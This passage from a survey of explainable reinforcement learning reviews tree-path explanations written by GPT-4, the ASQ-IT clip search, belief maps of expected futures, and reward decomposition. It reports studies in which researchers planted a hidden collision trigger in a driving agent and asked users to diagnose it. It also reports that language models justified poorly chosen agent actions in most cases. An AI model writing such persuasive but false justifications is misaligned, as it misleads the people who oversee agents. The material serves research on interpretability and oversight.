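The method needs no access to the agent's network, but because it uses DAgger, a fixed log of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

Suppose the delivery robot is at A3 with an empty gripper and goes left. The path through its tree might be "the gripper is empty", "the robot is in the top row" and "the robot is not at the shelf". A language model given this path could write that the robot goes left to fetch a part from the shelf. The tree doesn't contain this purpose. The model would have inferred it from the task description, and a robot that went left for another reason could have the same path.

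The model also selects which conditions to mention. In one of the sample explanations, the path for a rescue robot has 32 conditions, most of them about where the robots and the rubble are not. The expert's explanation mentions only that room (2, 2) contains rubble, and concludes that the robot is moving east to remove it. The path also lists rubble in room (3, 4), so identifying the rubble in room (2, 2) as the robot's target goes beyond what is in the tree.

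If the tree and the agent choose different actions in a state, the system gives no explanation. The trees matched the agents in 83 to 100% of cases in a search-and-rescue task, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent has to find a red ball among other objects. The explanations the system does give can still be wrong, since a tree can choose the same action as the agent for different reasons.

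### How accurate the explanations are

In the search-and-rescue task, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic treats the victims. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else. Zhang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand so they would know the true reason for every action. The accuracy tests therefore don't show how well the method explains a trained network.

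They compared explanations based on the tree's path with explanations for which the language model instead received either a sample of the agent's states and actions or only the current state and action. The table gives results for GPT-4, which an expert checked by hand. The rows for rescue and search cover states in which both kinds of agent would take the same action now but different actions next, and each figure in those rows is based on 20 explanations.

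| Agent | Information about the agent | Strategy correct | Exact goal correct | Next action correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue | Path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Rescue | Sampled states | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Rescue | None | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Search | Path | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Search | Sampled states | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Search | None | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Fixed | Path | 80% | – | 40% |
| Fixed | Sampled states | 5% | – | 65% |
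| Fixed | None | 0% | – | 35% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that every agent was trying to rescue people as soon as possible. This is a sensible guess about a rescue robot, so the explanations looked good when the agent behaved that way, but they were always wrong about the search agents' strategy. Testing only sensible agents would have missed this problem, because GPT-4 could guess their strategy from the task.

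The path corrected the strategy but often not the details. For search agents, GPT-4 named the right room in only 35% of these states and in 25% of the states where the agent was still several moves from its goal.

The last column comes from a follow-up question in which GPT-4 had to use its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. The path did worst on this question when a rescue agent was about to reach its goal, with 40% correct, compared with 65% with no information. A path covers only the tests behind the current action, so once the engineer has cleared the rubble, it may contain nothing about where to go next.

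Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank explanations by four language models in all three environments. The path-based explanations came first most often on nearly every criterion. An exception was factual correctness in Pac-Man, where the explanations GPT-4 wrote without any information about the agent came first in 40% of cases and those it wrote with the path came first in 32%.

The GPT-4 results date back to at least 2023, when the same accuracy figures appeared in *Understanding Your Agent*. Current language models are much stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes in reading a path. But they would still receive the same path, which doesn't show where the tree differs from the agent.

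### False statements

*Understanding Your Agent* also gives the share of texts that contained false statements or faulty reasoning. Across seven kinds of situation, this share was 0 to 15% for explanations based on the path and 12 to 60% for explanations without information about the agent. Giving GPT-4 sampled states sometimes led to a higher share than giving it no information, probably because it writes more cautiously without information. For answers about the next action, the share was 8 to 20% with the path and 28 to 42% without information.

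A text with a false statement was no more likely to lead to a wrong prediction than a text without one, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation behind it is true. The false statements may often have been about details that didn't affect the next move.

Errors in answers to follow-up questions can be harder to spot, because a reasonable inference about the tree may be wrong about the agent. In an example from *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the medic moves towards an unexplored room, and the user asks why it didn't consider the victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replies that the victim is missing from the list of features, so either the medic's observation didn't include the victim or the medic ignored it, which could be a flaw in its decision-making. But the agent may well have taken the victim into account. A feature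 can be missing from the path simply because the tree didn't need it to reproduce the action.

Users found such conversations helpful mainly when the agent did something unexpected. In *Understanding Your Agent*, 10 people who could chat with the explainer found the chat useful for search agents but not for rescue agents, which behaved as they had expected. GPT-4 also relied most on the path when the agent's behaviour was unexpected, because its own assumptions were wrong.

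### Whether people can use the text

In the 2025 study, 29 participants watched animations of the rescue agents and predicted the next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They predicted significantly better with path-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on sampled states, or a plain printout of the path.

The size of the improvement is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.0, 14.2 and 18.1, where the odds are the number of correct predictions divided by the number of wrong ones. For the comparison with no explanation, the main text gives a ratio of 4.0, but the appendix gives 14.2. If half of the predictions were correct without an explanation, a ratio of 4.0 would mean 80% were correct with one, and a ratio of 14.2 would mean 93%.

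Participants did about as well with the generated explanations as with those written by a human expert. The test comparing the two used only 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't, so it could have missed a considerable difference.

Participants made much better predictions with the path-based explanations than with those based on sampled states, but they did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as equally good or better, because it could have been true of some other agent.

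Participants also couldn't reliably spot false statements, and the ones they marked as false had no significant relation to the ones that were. False statements made an explanation less popular only when participants compared the generated text with the printout of the path, which contained no errors. Perhaps the printout helped them check the text, in which case it would be worth showing both.

### From a sentence to a clip

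*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) searches a library of recorded runs for clips that match a user's description, instead of generating explanations. At first, users could write anything they wanted, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for a formal search. In the final version, users choose from drop-down menus how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The menu options are predicates that an expert has defined for the task. For a simulated motorway, the menus allow 30,000 queries.

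Suppose a user wants to see how the car gets past slower traffic: "Show me clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, gets clear of it at some point, and ends in lane 4." ASQ-IT translates the menu choices into a formula of linear temporal logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time:

(lane1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane4

A predicate without a time operator refers to the first frame. F means "at some point from here on" and G means "in every frame from here on". The middle part therefore requires at least one frame in which the car isn't behind another. In a clip with a last frame, "F G lane4" means that the car is in lane 4 in that frame.

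Such formulas are easy to get wrong, which is a good argument for menus. The paper illustrates "always in lane 1" with two short sequences, but it swaps the one that satisfies the formula with the one that doesn't.

ASQ-IT then converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that signals when it has found a match. For this query, four states are enough. The automaton waits for a frame in which the car is in lane 1 behind another car, then for one in which it is clear, and then for lane 4. Here it reads an invented recording:

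| Frame | Lane | Behind a car | State of the automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | no | waiting |
| 2 | 1 | yes | started |
| 3 | 1 | yes | started |
| 4 | 2 | no | clear |
| 5 | 3 | no | clear |
| 6 | 4 | no | match |

The match in frame 6 marks the end of the clip. To find the beginning, ASQ-IT reverses the automaton for the formula and reads backwards from frame 6. It passes lane 4 and the clear frames and stops at frame 3, the first frame it reaches where the car is in lane 1 behind another, so the clip is frames 3 to 6. Frame 2 would also have been a valid start, but the backward search stops at the shortest clip. ASQ-IT then continues from frame 7 to look for more clips.

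The search reads each recording at most twice and took about 0.2 seconds on average, less time than building the automaton or producing the video. A clip shows something that happened in one run, so it doesn't depend on the Markov assumption, unlike a prediction from a graph of abstract states.

### Finding a faulty agent

In a first study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 participants matched queries with clips and descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. They did better than chance on all six, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

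For the second study, the researchers built a faulty driver. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that selects clips of important and varied states.

Everyone first saw two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers. They then used their system to test these suggestions and gave a final answer. An exact answer scored 3 points, and a partly correct answer scored 1. In the first round, people could also score 2 points by listing the exact trigger among several suggestions.

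| System | People | Average score before | Average score after | Exact final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT group improved, while the HIGHLIGHTS group started better but got worse. Part of that decline may come from the scoring. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS participants had earlier scored 2 points for a list, which wasn't possible in the final round, so two of them lost a point by choosing the wrong item. With so few people, the difference in final answers could also be due to chance. If the five exact answers had been spread at random over the 13 participants, at least four would have gone to the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time.

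How people worked is more informative than their scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected that "lane 2 and above a car" made the car lose control, asked for clips that began that way, and saw it happen. The user then asked for clips with the car above another in any lane, tested whether lane 2 alone was the trigger, and settled on the original suspicion. People with the fixed summary couldn't test alternatives like this. One of them complained that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because there was no way to refute a guess.

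The task suited the system because the menus contained both predicates that made up the trigger. If the car had become dangerous above a certain speed, no query could have isolated the cause, and participants asked for speed and distance to be added. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users also suggested triggers that had not yet appeared in the task, such as speed or changing lanes.

### True clips, false conclusions

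A set of accurate clips can mislead. The same user once specified an end lane to see whether the agent would reach it or crash on the way, and the interviewer had to explain that ASQ-IT returns only clips that match the whole query. If an agent attempts 100 changes from lane 1 to lane 4 and crashes in 30 of them, a query with lane 4 as the end lane returns only the 70 successes, which together suggest that the agent never fails.

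The user also has to draw conclusions from the clips. One participant became more confident in a partly correct answer because the clips seemed to confirm it. An empty result may mean that the agent never behaves that way, or only that the library contains no example.

Generated text gives the reader the language model's conclusion without the evidence that would contradict it. For example, the instructions for the rescue study include a convincing explanation that the medic moves west to reach a victim, but the next few moves show the medic walking past the victim without stopping.

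More recent models can have the same problem. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found that GPT-4o and two other language models justified a control agent's poorly chosen actions in 80 to 95% of cases. However, they tested only 20 cases per model, and the prompt was worded as if the action was right.

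The rescue study shows that people overlook false statements about agents, but it didn't measure whether they would then trust an agent that they shouldn't. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and maths exam problems. People accepted 57.3% of the answers when given no explanation and 66.0% when given an argument that the answer was correct.

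The increase was mostly for correct answers. Acceptance of these rose from 61 to 75%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53 to 58%, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. In the paper's own table, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which it calls "false trust", was highest without any explanation (47.3%, against 43.9% with the supporting text), yet the paper concludes that explanations increase it. The results do support the narrower claim that one-sided text leads people to accept somewhat more wrong answers. Text with arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%.

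### Predicting behaviour in new states

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the agent does next. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the predictor receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor receives the original input, output and explanation and predicts the output for a changed input, which corresponds to a what-if question about a policy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, but the explanations concern a language model's own answers, not an agent's policy.

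Language models cost less than people as predictors, but they can bypass the explanation, a problem named in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. For example, when GPT-4 was given sampled states of the fixed agents in the rescue task, it predicted 65% of their next actions correctly but never identified the reason for one. It had learned from the samples that these agents move north and south, and an agent in the northernmost row can only turn back. The explanation contributed nothing to these predictions. One check is to give the predictor an explanation from a different agent. If its accuracy stays the same, it isn't using the explanation.

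Amitai and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches by using a language model to translate free text into ASQ-IT queries, much as Terra and colleagues use one only to parse questions. A mistranslated question would produce the wrong clips rather than a false account of the agent, and the user could notice the mistake by reading the menu settings. Amitai and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy, because the menus currently prevent people from asking for things that the predicates can't express.

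## Intended outcomes that a value table does not record

People can watch clips of an agent and predict its next move without learning which outcome made the action worth choosing. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) therefore try to answer the question "What did you expect this action to lead to?" They prove that an agent's Q-values after training may not contain the answer, and propose recording it during training.

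### One Q-table, two futures

Suppose the delivery robot's floor shrinks to two rows and two columns, with the shelf at A1 and the bench at B2. The rewards stay the same: 20 for putting the part down at the bench and −1 for every other action. Once the robot carries a part, moving has these Q-values:

| Cell | Right | Down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (shelf) | 18 | 18 |
| A2 | 18 | 19 |
| B1 | 19 | 18 |
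| B2 (bench) | 19 | 19 |

Putting the part down at the bench is worth 20, and picking it up at the shelf is worth 17. From the shelf, going right and going down are equally good. After picking up the part, one robot might always go right, through A2, and another always down, through B1, even though both have exactly the same Q-table.

The proof assumes that a task has several optimal policies and that the explanation method sees only the finished Q-values. It then takes four steps:

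1. All optimal policies have the same Q-values, because each value is the best return anyone can achieve after that action.
2. Two of these policies may lead through different states.
3. A method that sees only the Q-values gets the same input for both, so it has to give the same answer.
4. That answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Yau and colleagues' own example is slightly weaker than the robot example. Its start state has two actions that lead to different states, and the best reward is 2 after either one. The start state's value is therefore 2 whichever action the agent takes, so a user can't infer the route from it. But a user who asks about one of the two actions and knows where it leads can see from the next state's Q-values how the agent would continue. In the robot example, the tie comes after the action in question, so the ambiguity remains.

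Their proof does not fully support their conclusion that no method applied after training can produce such explanations. If there is only one optimal policy and you know the transitions, you can follow the action with the highest Q-value from each state and list the states you reach. If you don't know the transitions, the Q-table isn't enough even with a single optimal policy, because "right" could lead through different rooms in two buildings and have the same value in both.

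### A second table

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to keep a second table during training, which they call a belief map, H. For each state and action, H(s, a) lists how often every state-action pair should occur from then on, with later occurrences discounted by γ. Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, changes one Q-value after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [R(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

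Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest Q-value there, and α is the learning rate. H changes at the same moment and by the same rule, except that a count replaces the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is 1 for the pair that has just occurred and 0 for all others.

Suppose both tables start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The robot puts a part down at B2, which earns 20 points and ends the episode:

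- Q(B2, put down) = 0 + 0.5 · (20 − 0) = 10
- H(B2, put down) = 0.5 for "put down at B2"

In the next episode it goes down from A2 to B2, which costs one point. "Put down" now has the highest Q-value at B2, so the update uses that action:

- Q(A2, down) = 0 + 0.5 · (−1 + 10 − 0) = 4.5
- H(A2, down) = 0.5 for "down at A2" and 0.25 for "put down at B2"

Multiplying each entry of H(A2, down) by its reward and adding the results gives 0.5 · (−1) + 0.25 · 20 = 4.5, the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this works after every update:

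Σ H(s, a)[x] · R(x) = Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all state-action pairs x. Both tables must start at zero, and the reward must depend only on the current state and action. The equation is true at the start because both sides are zero. Each update mixes old and new entries in the same proportions in both tables, so if the equation was true before an update, it's still true afterwards.

Because the equation doesn't require the Q-values to be correct, H also shows the future behind a mistaken value. But the equation can't identify the route. After long training, H for "pick up" contains either "right at A1" and "down at A2" or "down at A1" and "right at B1", and both versions add up to 17. Yau and colleagues checked their implementation by recovering the Q-values from H, a test that a table with the wrong route could also pass. The better reason to trust H is that it went through the same updates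 as the Q-table. (If the program breaks ties at random in each update, H will contain a mixture of both routes.)

The proof concerns only what the finished Q-table contains. Someone who had kept a complete log of the updates could replay them and compute H later. H is also much larger than the Q-table, and for the original robot with 120 Q-values it would have 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

### Blackjack, a pole and a taxi

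Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three small tasks. One was a simplified blackjack in which the player can only take another card or stop. With a hand of 10 against the dealer's 7, the map for taking a card showed that the agent expected to continue until its total was high. The map had a second peak at 20, because many cards count as 10.

In a taxi task, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. At first, the map of the agent's expected future overlaid several possible routes, including the outward and return journeys. These routes narrowed to the shortest path as the trip went on. Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how their expected futures differ. In one state, this revealed two equally good routes, a real case of the ambiguity in the proof. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

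For the taxi and CartPole, Yau and colleagues also trained Deep Q-Networks, with a second network to learn H. The guarantee no longer applies, because both networks start with random weights, which makes the equation false before the first update. Even if it were true at the start, each network would make its own approximation errors. The taxi maps were noticeably fuzzier, though they judged that the maps showed similar intentions. They give no error figures for these maps and didn't test whether users understood them. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to "correct" behaviour that was not at fault.

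Calling everything in H "intended" is also too strong. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter definition, under which an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. A robot surgeon may know that an operation could kill the patient without intending the death. H would include that death if it occurred in training, along with the recovery that the operation was meant to achieve.

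### Expected and actual futures

With a simulator, one can start in a chosen state, take the action and let the policy run. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) does this and describes the results with yes/no classifiers, as Hayes and Shah do. A user can ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall. The system raises the Q-values of the suggested actions near the current state, simulates the resulting policy and reports how its consequences differ from those of the agent's own policy. In a pilot study with 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of the policy to explanations of a single action.

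A simulation shows what the policy leads to now, while the belief map H shows the future outcomes the agent's values were based on during training. The two can differ if the environment or other agents' behavior has changed, or if the training data were unrepresentative. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its belief map overestimated the risk of going over 21, so the agent stopped taking cards too early. A simulation would show the early stops and their results, but not the overestimated risk that led to them.

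In CartPole, the tabular agent's belief map was more spread out than the simulated run, even without a fault in training. The simulation is deterministic, but the agent receives only which of 162 bins the state falls into, and many different futures can follow from one bin.

Running the simulator is the better way to find out whether a robot will deliver its part, because an outdated expectation would be misleading. The learned expectation helps explain why the agent made a bad choice, or whether it made a good one for a reason that no longer applies. Predicted paths through a graph, as in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, resemble the simulation because they describe where a policy tends to lead. The plans that Bush and colleagues found in a Sokoban agent's memory are closer to an expectation. Changing those plans changed the agent's moves, whereas changing H would have no effect because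 the agent never uses it.

### Separate values for separate rewards

Saulières counts 16 works that explain actions by expected states and 10 that explain them by expected rewards, often through reward decomposition. Reward decomposition splits the reward into types, such as the delivery bonus and the penalty for each step, and trains separate Q-values for each type. The agent chooses the action with the highest total Q-value.

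In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues compare two actions by subtracting these values for each reward type. Suppose one action is better by 5 points for delivery and 1 for time, but worse by 3 for battery use. Their "minimal sufficient explanation" keeps the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, which here is delivery alone. It also includes the disadvantage that makes this advantage necessary, which is battery use.

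The answer gives the kind of reward an action should bring, but not the route to it. On the small floor, both routes give "pick up" a value of 20 for delivery and −3 for the other actions, so decomposition can't distinguish between them.

A value table can also mislead if the values for each reward type are based on different future actions. The older HRA algorithm updates each type's values using the next action that is best for that type alone. In a grid world with gold, cliffs and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode with a reward of 15. The values for walking into the wall included both the treasure and some gold, as if the agent would still collect them later, but it collected neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every type's values using the action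 with the highest total value. They prove that the separate values, when stored in a table, then converge to those of the optimal policy.

The decomposed values also exposed a problem in LunarLander. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended mainly on extra rewards for speed and distance, which designers had added to guide training. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes another gap between expected and actual futures. Its agent learned to play a strategy game with SARSA, an algorithm whose values include the effects of the random actions an agent takes to explore. Some of those random actions had damaged friendly units. After training, the agent apparently never attacked friendly units if it had another option, but it still expected large penalties for damaging them,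 even when it attacked enemies. Simulating the final policy would not have revealed this expectation.

Of the 124 people in the study, eight noticed the agent's exaggerated fear, and all eight had seen bars showing the separate values. Only people who saw both the bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. At three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both made the worst predictions, and some participants found the amount of information confusing.

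### When an outcome should occur

H adds up visits over the whole future, so it can't show whether the agent expects an event soon or much later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time instead. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. These similar values don't show that the first route gives all its reward at the end, while the second gives some at every step after the first.

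Their network outputs the expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything after that. Training it only to get the total right didn't produce the correct individual rewards, as expected, since many sequences have the same total. They retrained existing Atari agents this way with little effect on their play. In Breakout, one retrained agent scored 399 points and the original scored 387. The explanations describe the retrained agent rather than the original. In Space Invaders, the network predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. Towers and colleagues add that nobody has shown that methods like H, which split the value by state, work in complex environments.

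Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, collect new experience in a trained policy's environment to predict the probability of chosen events at each future step. This doesn't contradict Yau and colleagues' proof, because the method uses more than the Q-values. It predicts what the policy will lead to, rather than recovering the outcomes on which the original Q-values were based.

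In one test, a taxi uses fuel and gets stuck in traffic on one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps and finish without refuelling. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until step 18 or later. Van der Waa and colleagues' method can report the single most likely future, which here has no delays, but the chance of making nine moves without a delay is only 39%.

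The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001, but some individual errors were large. For actions the policy chose, the largest errors were between 12 and 28 percentage points, depending on the event. For other actions, they reached 44 points for dropping off the passenger and 78 for moving. Answers to "why not" questions depend on the predictions for these other actions, so they can occasionally be far off.

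Another way to avoid a mismatch is to make the agent choose its actions from the predictions it reports. The agents in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) predict how much of each named feature will accumulate, then compute their Q-values from these predictions. This requires choosing meaningful features before training, and the formula that combines the predictions can be hard to interpret.

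In *ANTE* (2026), agents that write software record, before each tool call, whether they expect a particular test to pass and whether they expect the command to run without an error. A program later compares both predictions with the result. In one example, the agent expects a test to fail because it hasn't yet fixed the bug. Unlike H, this record doesn't need a table of states, but it covers only the result of the next command, not the later outcome that the command is meant to help achieve.
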